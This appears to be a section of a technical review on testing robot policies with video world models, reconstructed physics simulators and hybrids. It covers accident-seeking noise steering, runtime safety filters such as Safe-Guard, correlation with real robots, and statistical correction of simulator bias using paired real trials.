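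Several features of the design also count against the claim. The system uses one camera above the table, and from there a gripper pressing into the table looks much like one hovering just over it. A judge that checks only whether the apple is on the plate would pass a run that got it there unsafely. The video model also takes a policy's internal vector as input instead of its movements, and a new policy's vectors may be unlike any in the training data. New policies are the ones that most need a safety check.

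### Impossible and harmful instructions

In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how video models respond to impossible or harmful instructions. The seven models, including Kling 2.6, Veo 3.1 Fast and two sizes of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, received a starting image from DROID and a written instruction, but no motor commands. Three people rated each of 1,260 videos.

Some instructions named objects that weren't in the scene. When told to move a white cup that wasn't there, Kling and the larger Cosmos model both added one to the video and showed it being moved. Kling's average score for completing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 when the instruction conflicted with the scene or with physics and 0.84 for ordinary instructions. Evaluators whose video model also receives the instruction, such as WorldEval, may have the same weakness.

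Other instructions told the robot to break things or attack people. Nine of Kling's ten videos about damaging the surroundings got the lowest safety score, as did five of its ten about attacking people. For Veo 3.1 Fast, the counts were five and three. In one Kling video, the robot picked up a racket and swung it towards a person.

Li and colleagues gave high safety scores to videos that refused, weakened or redirected the harmful action. That makes sense if the videos will train robots, but an evaluator needs to see the harm. If a policy's commands swing a racket at somebody, the video has to show the racket hitting them. A world model that softened violent movements would score well here but hide the accidents a tester needs to find. The low scores therefore don't show that these models are unsuitable for policy testing. They also don't show that the models are suitable, because the models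 were following a sentence rather than a policy's commands, and Li and colleagues didn't compare any of the videos with a real robot.

### Steering the video towards an accident

Generating more and more rollouts is a slow way to find a rare accident. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for one directly. Once the starting images and the robot's actions are fixed, the video from a diffusion model depends only on the random noise ε from which it starts. They therefore look for the noise that produces a described accident, such as "the coffee beans spill":

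$$\max_{\epsilon}\; C_{\text{sem}}\bigl(\text{video}(\epsilon)\bigr) + C_{\text{pla}}(\epsilon)$$

For the first term, the score is the log-probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "no" when asked whether the video matches the description. The program adjusts the noise by following the gradient of this score, in ten steps for a robot arm.

The second term keeps the noise looking random. Ctrl-World starts from 57,600 random numbers, and a vector of that many random numbers nearly always has a length within 2 of 240, the square root of 57,600. The term penalises noise of any other length, as well as patterns among the numbers. Without it, the search can reach noise unlike any used in the model's training, and the resulting video may show an accident that could not happen.

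Seo and colleagues tried this on six tasks with a version of Ctrl-World that they had trained further on about 150 attempts per task, including failures. They generated videos from the starting images and actions of 100 recorded attempts that had failed. Steering raised the share of these failures that appeared in the videos from 54 to 94 per cent. But the test included no successful attempts, so a model that always showed failure would have scored 100 per cent.

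Measuring false alarms requires attempts that are known to be unable to fail. Seo and colleagues had these in a toy problem with a simulated car whose steering reverses at random, because they could calculate which of 5,000 drives might hit an obstacle. Steered sampling found possible crashes that ordinary sampling missed and raised few false alarms, but it raised many more without the term for plausible noise. For the robot arm, they give some reassuring examples. Steered sampling produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans, but not from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets.

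A steered video shows that an accident is possible according to the model, but not how likely it is. In the toy problem, the steering reverses with a probability of 0.2 at each step. A crash that needs ten reversals in a row therefore has a chance of about one in ten million, but it still counts as possible. A tester who compared two policies by their steered accidents could reject the safer one.

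Steering also can't make a model show an accident it never learned. Seo and colleagues steered two versions of Vista, a world model for driving, towards collisions. Even with steering, the version trained without collisions matched the description less well than the version trained on collisions did with random sampling. A developer who wants a world model to show breaking glass would probably still need to train it on recordings of breaking glass.

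### Checks while the robot is running

A world model can also screen a robot's movements while the robot is working. This is easier than testing a policy in advance, because every check starts from a fresh camera image and looks only about a second ahead. It also produces different evidence, because a check can prevent an accident without measuring how often the policy would have caused one. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish planning with a model inside the control loop from evaluation with a model. They point out that the quality of an evaluation is limited by how independent the evaluator is of the system under test and how well it covers the conditions in which the robot will work.

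*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a policy that can generate video as well as actions. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, and its video part generates a small image of the likely outcome. A separate network called Safe-Guard receives the current images, the joint readings, the commands and the generated outcome. It gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole, then uses the highest score. If that score passes a threshold, the robot makes a short retreat and the policy tries again. The check takes 32 milliseconds.

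The labels are the strongest part of this work. Shan and colleagues altered expert movements, executed them in two simulators and on a real arm, and recorded what happened. A chunk counted as hazardous if, for example, the arm hit the table, an object slipped, or a knife touched a person's hand in the simulation. This gave 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard caught 92.5 per cent of the hazards and wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of the safe chunks. It was less reliable on four tasks it hadn't trained on, where the average of the two rates, hazards caught and safe chunks accepted, was 75.9 per cent.

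The real-arm tests used three kinds of staged hazard, with 20 layouts each. Two observers who didn't know which check was active counted the accidents from video. The simulated trials covered four tasks from the training data in new scenes.

| Check before each chunk | Staged hazards, real arm (of 60) | Hazardous trials, simulation (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 27.0% |
| Collision check from depth images | 19 | not tested |
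| Safe-Guard without generated outcomes | 13 | 16.8% |
| Monitor with its own small world model | 11 | 15.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 6 | 10.8% |

There were 3 false alarms in 60 real runs without obstacles, and task success was about the same with the check as without it.

Safe-Guard prevented 30 of the 43 accidents on the real arm without generated outcome images and 37 with them, so the images account for a minority of the gain. The seven extra could be due to chance, but the images also helped in the simulated trials. They helped most with slips and falls. The arm's commands are usually enough to predict whether it will hit the table, but not whether a mug will drop off its hook. In simulation, a collision check given the exact geometry cut unwanted contacts from 52 to 11 trials in 400, but cut falls and slips only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut falls and slips to 25.

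Safe-Guard also worked slightly better with the policy's own video part than with a separately trained world model. This is consistent with the advice about independence, because Safe-Guard learned from executed accidents and so could learn to allow for the video's mistakes, which a policy evaluator without labels from such accidents can't do.

Any check of this kind fails if the world model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, study this case. Their filter takes control from the policy when a learned safety value V gets too low. They trained V inside the world model, so it inherits the model's errors. To compensate, they compare each predicted state with the state that the next camera images imply, and use the recent differences to set a radius q around the next prediction ẑ. The filter then acts on the worst value within that radius:

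$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. When they go wrong, it becomes more cautious.

A test with a simulated car shows why the correction uses real observations. Cao and Bansal added a slippery patch that was missing from the training data and made the car 1.5 times as fast. An existing filter that relies on disagreement between several models barely reacted, because the models kept making similar predictions, and the car crashed. The new filter uses the difference between predicted and observed states, which rose at once, and it steered the car away in time.

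Cao and Bansal then made 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, their new filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best competing method. They say that their method reacts to errors only after the errors appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

A test before deployment can't use this correction, because every image after the first is generated and there is no real image to compare it with.

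### Counting misses and false alarms

To find out whether a world model can foresee accidents, a tester would choose the scenes in advance, record the model's prediction for each, and then run all of them on the robot, including those the model predicts will be safe. The outcomes should be measured where possible, because viewers would miss light contacts in a video of the real run, just as they do in the generated one. The tester can put a force sensor in a foam hand, use a cheap sheet of glass in place of a laptop screen, and weigh how much of a drink spilled.

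SafeStage could supply part of this without danger. Its program already records contact force, displacement and stability, so a developer could give a world model the same starting images and actions and compare the results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't fully capture real material damage, so testing breakage would still require physical props.

The tester has to count misses and false alarms separately. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a world model misses fewer than one hazard in ten, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. False alarms matter because accidents are rare. If a video evaluator were as accurate on whole attempts as Safe-Guard is on single chunks, it would report accidents in 8.9 per cent of attempts for a policy that causes them in 1 per cent, and only about one alarm in ten would be real. For a policy that causes accidents in 2 per cent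 of attempts, it would report 9.8 per cent, so a developer could hardly tell the two policies apart.

Results with no accidents are just as hard to interpret. About 3,000 real attempts without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below one in 1,000. A world model can generate 3,000 attempts in a few days of computing, but if it misses half of all accidents, 3,000 accident-free attempts show only that the rate is below one in 500. If nobody has measured how many accidents the model misses, those attempts put no upper limit on the accident rate.

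## Is a generated video a better test than a reconstructed physics simulation?

The main alternative to testing a policy in a video world model is *real-to-sim* evaluation, in which testers rebuild a real scene in a physics simulator and run the policy there. The published evidence doesn't favour either approach overall. Reconstruction looks more trustworthy for rigid objects in a scene worth rebuilding, while generated video covers more scenes, as well as materials that simulators model badly. The direct comparisons are weak evidence, because each came from a group that had built one of the systems, and that group's system always won.

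### Rebuilding a scene

Most of this work starts from SIMPLER, a physics-based test from 2024. SIMPLER combines hand-built scene geometry and tuned lighting and textures with pixels from a real photograph, pasted behind the simulated objects. A pasted background fits only one camera position, so SIMPLER can't supply the images from a moving wrist camera that most current policies need.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, rebuild the whole scene in three dimensions, so the simulator can render it from any angle:

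1. The tester films the scene and the robot in separate videos of two to five minutes, with a printed calibration board in the scene to fix its scale and orientation.
2. A program works out where the camera was in each frame and fits a *Gaussian splat*, a cloud of coloured, partly transparent discs. It adjusts the discs until pictures rendered from them match the video.
3. From the splat, the program extracts a *mesh*, a surface made of small triangles. The physics engine uses the mesh to compute contact, and the splat supplies the images.
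4. The tester photographs each object, and a generative model turns the photos into a 3D model, including the sides that no photo shows.
5. The tester arranges everything in an editor, estimates the objects' masses and writes a rule for success, such as the scissors being in the container. Contact settings such as friction stay at the simulator's defaults.
6. The policy runs in closed loop, as it would in a world model, but the physics engine computes each new state and a program renders the images from it.

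The picture of the robot has to move with its joints, so the program attaches each disc to one rigid part of the arm. If the disc's centre is at p in the scan, and the joint angles are q, its new position is

$$p' = R(q)\,p + t(q)$$

where R and t are the rotation and shift of that part, calculated from the arm's geometry.

The simulated arm also has to respond to commands as the real one does. Jain and colleagues found this easier when the policy commands joint positions than when it commands joint speeds. Suppose a simulated joint turns 0.01 radians a second too fast. After ten seconds of speed commands it is 0.1 radians off, which puts a gripper half a metre from the joint 5 centimetres out of place. Each position command sets the target afresh, so the error doesn't build up.

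A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and less than an hour in total. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the work. It finds the objects in a single video, builds a model of each in about five minutes, gives drawers and cabinets working joints, and uses a vision-language model to estimate mass and friction. Three minutes of manual correction per object raised the F1 scores for matching the real geometry from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99, where 1 is perfect. Those scores measure only shape, so they don't show whether the estimated friction is right.

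### Do the scores match real robots?

Jain and colleagues built replicas of six real scenes at two universities, with tasks such as stacking blocks and moving a cup. They tested π0.5, versions of π0 and a policy built on PaliGemma, running each policy 20 times per scene on the real robot and 50 times in the replica. They scored both sets of runs on the same partial-credit scale. The correlation between real and replica scores averaged 0.9, and in the worst scene it was 0.81.

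Those results depend on adjusting the policies first. Jain and colleagues recorded about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes and trained every policy briefly on a mixture of 90 per cent real and 10 per cent simulated data. Without this *co-training*, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. The simulated demonstrations didn't have to come from the test scenes or tasks. But the policy tested in the simulator isn't quite the one the developer started with, and too much co-training lowered the correlation again.

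They blame the difference between rendered and real images, based on an experiment that mixed the two worlds. When a policy received real images while the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements, its performance didn't drop. When it received rendered images while the real arm carried out its commands, performance fell by about 25 per cent over three tasks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the two conditions also differed in contact physics. In the first, the real arm touched real objects. In the second, a simulated arm followed the real one and the simulated objects determined success, so the drop could come from the images, the contacts or both.

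Ranawaka and colleagues did not use co-training. They tested five published policies on four easier tasks, and three policies on three harder tasks after further training on 50 real demonstrations per task. They also ran the same policies in PolaRiS. The table gives success rates averaged over the policies.

| Task | Policies | Real | SimFoundry | PolaRiS, no co-training | r, SimFoundry | r, PolaRiS |
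|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve fruits | 5 | 25% | 30% | 13% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 50% | 0.91 | −0.40 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 3% | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| Stack dishware | 3 | 80% | 33% | 3% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Store marker | 3 | 47% | 8% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0% | 0.91 | undefined |

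SimFoundry's mean correlation is 0.911, but its success rates on the last three tasks are 36 points too low. On the first four tasks, they are within 9 points of the real ones on average, with almost no overall bias. The correlation on throwing away trash depends on one policy that succeeded 4 per cent of the time in the simulator, while the other two never succeeded. The harder tasks may need more accurate contact physics, or the extra training on real images may have made the policies more sensitive to rendered ones. The test can't separate these explanations because the tasks and the policies changed together.

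Scoring each step of a task separately raised the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. This method helps most on long tasks where one difficult step makes nearly every attempt fail.

Training a policy in a physics simulator can inflate its score there, just as training in a video model can. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 on demonstrations generated in one of their reconstructed scenes. Its success rate on the 13 tasks it had practised rose from 30 to 61 per cent in the simulator, but only from 28 to 46 per cent on the real robot. The simulator therefore overestimated the real success rate by 2 points before the training and by 15 points after it.

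Other reconstruction systems have similar correlations, but with less evidence. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of policy on three tasks, with predicted success rates close to the real ones. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), RobotArena ∞ ranked six VLAs in the same order as 8,749 human comparisons, but its check against real execution covers only one task and three policies. The people were comparing simulated attempts, so they could agree with the automatic judge even if the simulation were wrong.

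### Head-to-head comparisons

WorldEval, by Li and colleagues, tested four policies on a two-armed robot: OpenVLA, π0, DexVLA and Diffusion Policy. The study covered five tasks, with 40 attempts each, and more than 1,000 real trials in all. On three of the tasks, it also compared the video model with a physics-based baseline.

| Task | r, WorldEval | r, physics baseline | MMRV, WorldEval | MMRV, physics baseline |
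|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a mat | 0.958 | 0.328 | 0.000 | 0.332 |
| Strike a block with a hammer | 0.887 | 0.442 | 0.133 | 0.266 |
| Hand a block from arm to arm | 0.980 | 0.465 | 0.000 | 0.187 |

The two sides were not equally prepared. Li and colleagues trained the video model on recordings from their own robot, along with internal signals from the policies under test. The baseline was the RoboTwin simulator, which has the same type of robot. At each step, Midjourney, a general-purpose image generator, redrew the simulator's picture to look more realistic before the policy received it. SIMPLER instead adjusts the simulator's textures. The policies under test got no co-training. An image generator that redraws every frame separately could also shift a cup by a centimetre or change its shape between frames. WorldEval beat this particular baseline, but that is little evidence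 of how it would compare with a scene reconstructed from a scan.

WorldEval's other ranking results have a related problem. The correlation stayed at 0.927 when the three tasks moved to an office, a living room and a kitchen. Predicted success rates also rose as a policy trained longer, from 7.5 to 60 per cent for π0 on one sorting task. This may not show that WorldEval can rank checkpoints, because the video model had trained on signals from each policy's final checkpoint. Li and colleagues acknowledge that signals from less-trained versions differ and make the video worse. An early checkpoint might therefore score low because its signals differ from the training data, and a new, better checkpoint might be underrated for the same reason.

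Jain and colleagues ran the comparison in the other direction, rolling out their policies in Ctrl-World and having people score the videos. Objects often changed or appeared wrongly when the robot touched them, which made scoring hard, and the policies came out in the wrong order, with an MMRV of 0.22. Ctrl-World had already trained on recordings from the same type of robot, but Jain and colleagues describe no extra training for these scenes, whereas the policies had co-trained for PolaRiS.

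PolaRiS did just as badly when Ranawaka and colleagues compared it with SimFoundry. Its MMRV averaged 0.23 over the seven tasks, against 0.018 for SimFoundry. They treated the two simulators alike by adapting the policies to neither, but this skipped a step that Jain and colleagues had already found necessary. Their test shows that SimFoundry is easier to use with an unmodified policy, but not how PolaRiS compares when a tester follows its full procedure.

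Scores from PolaRiS, a reconstructed simulation, had a correlation of 0.98 with the RoboArena leaderboard, about the same as the best video evaluators. But PolaRiS used six scenes of its own with only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues caution that these cover a small part of what RoboArena tests. Because these scenes predict the leaderboard almost as well as generated video of the leaderboard's own scenes, the correlation probably reflects each policy's general ability more than the accuracy of either method.

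A fairer comparison would use the same real trials, give both developers the same recordings and preparation time, and have a laboratory without its own evaluator do the runs.

### Wrong numbers and broken laws

A physics engine applies the same laws at every step, so its errors come mostly from simplified equations and wrong values for things like mass and friction. Two fingers that each press on an object with force F can lift it if

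$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

where μ is the friction coefficient and mg the object's weight. A 0.4-kilogram mug weighs 3.9 newtons. Suppose policy A presses with 10 newtons and policy B with 30. If the simulator's friction is 0.5, the grips can hold 10 and 30 newtons, and both policies succeed. If the real mug is wet and its friction is 0.15, they can hold only 3 and 9 newtons, so A drops it. The simulator would rate the policies equally when B is clearly better.

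However, the tester can find this error without a robot. Running both policies with friction values from 0.1 to 0.5 would show that A fails below 0.2 while B holds the mug throughout. The tester then knows that the mug's friction is worth measuring, and can correct that one number.

A video model has no friction setting to correct. Its response to a weak grip depends on its training recordings, how closely the movement resembles them, and the noise it starts from. The mug may slip in one rollout, stay in the hand in the next, and turn into a bowl in a third. The error can also differ between policies in ways that no one can calculate in advance, so a misranking is harder to foresee, even when the average error is small.

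The direction of the error also varies. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, policies did better in both of the world models tested than on the real robot, on tasks such as putting a banana in a box. SimFoundry's scores on the harder tasks were far too low, and a policy that doesn't recognise a rendered scene can fail before contact physics matters. But the Veo-based simulator also underestimated success, so a developer can't assume that video scores will be too high and physics scores too low.

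### Scenes, materials and computing

| | Reconstructed physics | Video world model |
|---|---|---|
| New scene | Up to 20 minutes of work, under an hour in total | One set of starting images, once the model is trained |
| New object | Needs a 3D model, with estimated mass and friction | Needs only to appear in the starting images |
| Rigid contact | Computed from shapes and forces | Learned, and often the point where the video breaks |
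| Cloth and other soft objects | Hard to model | Can be generated, with uncertain accuracy |
| Repeating an attempt | Same starting state every time | Same starting images, plus random noise that the tester can fix |
| Deciding success | A program reads the objects' positions | A person or a network judges the video |

Which method takes less setup depends on how many scenes a tester needs. Rebuilding 500 scenes at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours, whereas Jeon and colleagues started RoboWorld's attempts from existing photographs and needed only computing time. But a tester who wants 1,000 attempts in a single kitchen needs only one reconstruction, and can then move the objects around without photographing every layout.

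The video model has to be trained first. Li and colleagues needed 1,400 recorded attempts and about 11 hours on eight GPUs to train theirs, though a team that trains policies on real data usually has such recordings already. A video model can go wrong on an object that appears in the starting image but not in its training data, while a physics engine moves an unfamiliar object by the same laws as any other, as long as the object's 3D model is good.

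The strongest argument for video is that physics engines handle soft materials such as cloth badly, as Mei and colleagues note. Neither PolaRiS nor SimFoundry was tested on liquids. Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues that simulates soft objects with Gaussian splats, but it was used to test single-task policies in scenes from the policies' training data. Wang and colleagues' video-based Interactive World Simulator agreed well with a real robot on threading a rope and sweeping up small pieces, though only from familiar starting layouts. None of these studies ran the same soft-object task in both kinds of evaluator, so the advantage of video is plausible but unmeasured.

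### Generated images on simulated physics

A hybrid uses a physics engine to compute where everything is and a video model to generate what the cameras would show. This should avoid the worst errors of both approaches, if the generated images match the simulator's state.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such a system for self-driving cars. The driving policy chooses an action, and a simulator called AlpaSim updates the scene and draws a simplified picture of it, with lane lines, traffic lights, and boxes for other vehicles and pedestrians. OmniDreams, a video model, turns that picture into realistic camera images and returns them to the policy. The model also takes its earlier frames, to keep the scene consistent, and a text description of the weather and lighting, so a tester can rerun a drive in snow without changing the road. NVIDIA adapted OmniDreams from Cosmos with about 21,000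 hours of driving video. With one camera, the system generates 68 frames a second on a single GPU.

NVIDIA's developers say that driving simulators based on reconstruction struggle once a car leaves the recorded stretch of road or a tester wants to add something new. The hybrid still lets a program detect a collision from the simulator's positions, without anyone having to judge it from the video. But AlpaSim's tests are also limited in realism because the paths of other road users are fixed in advance, for example from recordings, so a recorded car won't brake when the policy cuts in front of it.

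Boxes and lane lines describe most of what matters in driving, where the aim is to avoid contact. A robot hand has to make contact, and a good policy can miss a cup's handle if the picture shows it a centimetre too far left. WorldEval's physics baseline was in effect a hybrid of simulator and image generator, with Midjourney redrawing RoboTwin's images, and it ranked policies badly. Unlike that baseline, OmniDreams is trained to follow the simulator's picture and has a memory of earlier frames.

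Jain and colleagues suggest combining world models with physics simulation for robot arms as well. Developers could check such a hybrid far more easily than a pure video model, because the simulator stores the correct position of every object. A vision program could locate the cup in each generated image and compare its position with the stored one. The tester could then discard any attempt in which the two positions differ by more than the gripper can tolerate. Attempts in which the video goes wrong at contact would still be the most likely to be discarded, so the tester would also have to report how many attempts they discarded for each policy.

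## How can a few real trials correct a biased score?

A tester can run some attempts both on the robot and in the evaluator, estimate the evaluator's average error from them, and subtract it from the score. The evaluator can be a video model, a physics simulator or a hybrid, and it doesn't have to be accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the general method for combining many machine predictions with a few real measurements. Its way of estimating an average is much older, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Doubly robust estimators in off-policy evaluation correct a model's predicted rewards in the same way.

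### The estimate and its error

The tester runs a policy in N scenes in the world model only, and in n further scenes both ways, with the same starting images and instruction. Let f be 1 if the judge passes a generated attempt and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the real attempt. The corrected success rate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{generated rate}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - Y_i)}_{\text{average error in the pairs}}$$

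The second term is the *rectifier*. It includes the judge's mistakes as well as the video's, because it compares the final verdict with what really happened. The squared standard error of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2_{f-Y} = d - b^2$$

where d is the share of pairs in which the two outcomes disagree and b is the average error. Generated rollouts take little effort, so N can be large and the second term small. With real trials alone, the squared standard error is $\sigma^2_Y/n$.

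Suppose 2,000 generated rollouts succeed 70 per cent of the time, and 100 pairs turn out like this:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated success | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Generated failure | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The average error is 66 − 52 = 14 points, so the corrected success rate is 70 − 14 = 56 per cent. The outcomes disagree in 18 pairs, so $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is 0.18 − 0.14² = 0.160. The standard error is

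$$\sqrt{\frac{0.160}{100} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{2000}} = 0.041$$

compared with 0.050 for the 100 real trials alone. The 95 per cent interval narrows from 42–62 per cent to 48–64 per cent. A tester would need about 146 real trials to get the same precision without the world model.

The estimate is higher than the real success rate of 52 per cent because generated attempts succeeded less often in the paired scenes (66 per cent) than in the others (70 per cent). The paired scenes were therefore probably a little harder, so the method raises the real rate by the same 4 points.

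The saving is modest. The 46 real trials would take about two hours of work at two and a half minutes each, while the 2,000 rollouts would take about 48 GPU-hours at RoboWorld's speed. More rollouts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would make the 100 pairs equivalent to only 156 real trials.

### What the method assumes

The correction stays valid however wrong the world model is. If generated attempts succeed at an average rate F and real ones at an average rate R, the estimate averages F − (F − R) = R. If the world model shows every attempt succeeding, the estimate equals the success rate of the real trials, so the generated attempts waste some computing but don't bias the result.

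This correction depends on drawing the pairs from the same conditions as the other rollouts. Suppose half the scenes are tidy and half are cluttered, and the world model overestimates success by 10 points in the tidy ones and 30 in the cluttered ones. If the tester runs real trials only in tidy scenes, the method subtracts 10 points instead of 20.

The extra rollouts improve the estimate only if they start from new scenes of the same kind as those in the real trials. If all 2,000 rollouts start from the same 100 images as the real trials, the two generated success rates estimate the same quantity and cancel out, apart from noise, so the tester is left with only the real success rate.

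Angelopoulos and colleagues also require that the predictions don't depend on the paired data. If a developer trains the world model on the paired attempts, or adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with their results, the errors on those attempts will be smaller than on others.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends targeted real checks for uncertain cases. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the checked scenes are no longer a random sample. A tester can still use these checks by fixing each scene's chance of a real trial in advance and weighting its error by the inverse of that chance. If scenes with broken video have a 20 per cent chance and the rest have 2 per cent, errors count 5 times in the broken scenes and 50 times in the others. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing real-robot trials, with a limit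 of 100, across different camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions.

### When the gain disappears

The 100 pairs could have had the same success rates, 52 and 66 per cent, with more or fewer disagreements:

| Pairs that disagree | Only the generated attempt succeeds | Only the real attempt succeeds | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 | 0.036 | 191 |
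| 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.041 | 146 |
| 22 | 18 | 4 | 0.046 | 118 |
| 26 | 20 | 6 | 0.050 | 99 |
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 0.063 | 64 |

At 26 disagreements the gain is gone, and beyond that the correction makes the estimate worse than the real trials alone.

A weighted version avoids most of this loss. It multiplies every generated score by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ never gives a larger variance than the real measurements alone. With unlimited rollouts and the best λ, each pair is worth

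$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

real trials, where ρ is the correlation between real and generated outcomes over attempts by the same policy. That is 1.3 trials at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. In the example with 18 disagreements, the best λ is 0.67, and the 100 pairs become worth about 172 real trials. With 40 disagreements, λ drops to 0.20 and the pairs are worth 104. (Testers have to estimate λ, and doing so from the same few pairs can make the interval too narrow.)

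Even a perfect simulator may help little. If a policy succeeds half the time in every scene, purely by chance, no simulator can predict which attempts will succeed. The correction helps only to the extent that success depends on the scene and the world model captures that dependence.

### Correlation across policies is not enough

Most papers report correlation across policies, but the correction depends on how well predicted and real outcomes agree on individual attempts by the same policy. Suppose five policies really succeed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and the world model predicts exactly those rates, but its predictions for individual attempts match the real outcomes only by chance. The correlation across policies is 1 and the MMRV is 0. But for every policy, the rectifier has twice the variance of the real outcomes, so 100 pairs with the plain correction give an estimate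 no more precise than 50 real trials would.

*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven RoboArena policies in its world model and had people judge the 105 resulting videos. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.61 across the policies. But only 9 of the real attempts had succeeded, and the world model reproduced 3 of them. The published accuracy figures imply that it also showed 7 real failures as successes, for a total of 13 disagreements. It therefore got 88 per cent of the outcomes right, while always predicting failure would have got 91 per cent right. With this many disagreements, a plain correction would make the 105 pairs equivalent to only about 66 real trials.

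*WALL-SS* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested five checkpoints of a policy on six tasks, with 20 matched starting layouts each, on a real robot and in closed loop in its video model. Annotators labelled the 600 pairs of outcomes without knowing which system had produced each outcome. The outcomes agreed in 527 pairs. The model showed 45 of the 332 real failures as successes and 28 of the 268 real successes as failures. With these counts, the formula gives a rectifier variance of 0.121, against 0.247 for the real outcomes, so each pair would be worth about two real trials.

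That figure is probably too high for testing a single checkpoint on a single task, because some of the agreement comes from differences between easy and hard tasks and between weak and strong checkpoints. If the real success rates across the 30 combinations had a standard deviation of 25 points, a pair would be worth about 1.5 trials within one combination.

The correction is least likely to help with the best policies. If a policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time, its outcomes have a variance of only 0.0475, so a plain correction makes the estimate worse once more than about 5 per cent of the pairs disagree. In *WALL-SS*, 12 per cent of pairs disagreed. For an accident that happens in 1 per cent of attempts, the limit is about 1 per cent disagreement.

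### A test on a real robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a Franka arm and a physics simulator, in a system called SureSim. The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They used up to about 2,100 objects from RoboCasa for the extra simulated scenes. A rollout could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

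One policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested on other objects. Its real score for each object was the average over five starting positions. Another policy, the vision-language-action model π0, was trained further on seven objects and given one real attempt for each object and position.

To make the pairs agree better, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in both environments. They also averaged 20 simulated rollouts from positions within a 2-centimetre square around each real position, which reduces the effect of chance in any single rollout. The table gives results with 60 pairs.

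| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of the rectifier | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, π0 had an average real score of 0.98, which left almost nothing for the simulator to predict.

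By the variance formula, 60 pairs for the tomato policy should be as informative as more than 100 real trials. But the 90 per cent interval shrank only from 0.187 to 0.160, about what 80 real trials would give. Most of the difference probably arises because Badithela and colleagues used an interval that is guaranteed to hold for small samples, whereas the formula assumes that averages are normally distributed.

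*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted correction with an approximate interval. Badithela and colleagues tested that kind of interval, using one simulator in place of reality, and found that it could miss the true score more often as they added simulated rollouts.

The savings depend on treating the 120 real objects and the RoboCasa objects as one population. With four positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the added ones. The method treats that gap as chance and lowers the real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. But these scores are averages over 100 random draws from the 120 objects, which should even out most of the luck, so the added objects may be harder. In that case, the corrected score describes a mix of objects that the real robot was never tested on. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real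 objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

A video world model would not need the 3D models, and its starting images could come from the same kitchens or workbenches as the real trials. Badithela and colleagues leave this to future work. Developers who already run matched real and generated attempts, as Ma and colleagues did with PiL-World, have much of what they would need for this.

### Comparing two policies

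An evaluator's error differs between policies, so each policy needs its own pairs. Ten checkpoints with 100 pairs each would take about 42 hours of robot work. If a developer only wants to know which of two policies is better, the errors they share cancel out. With D for the error on one paired attempt, real score minus generated,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_1 - D_2) = \mathrm{Var}(D_1) + \mathrm{Var}(D_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(D_1, D_2)$$

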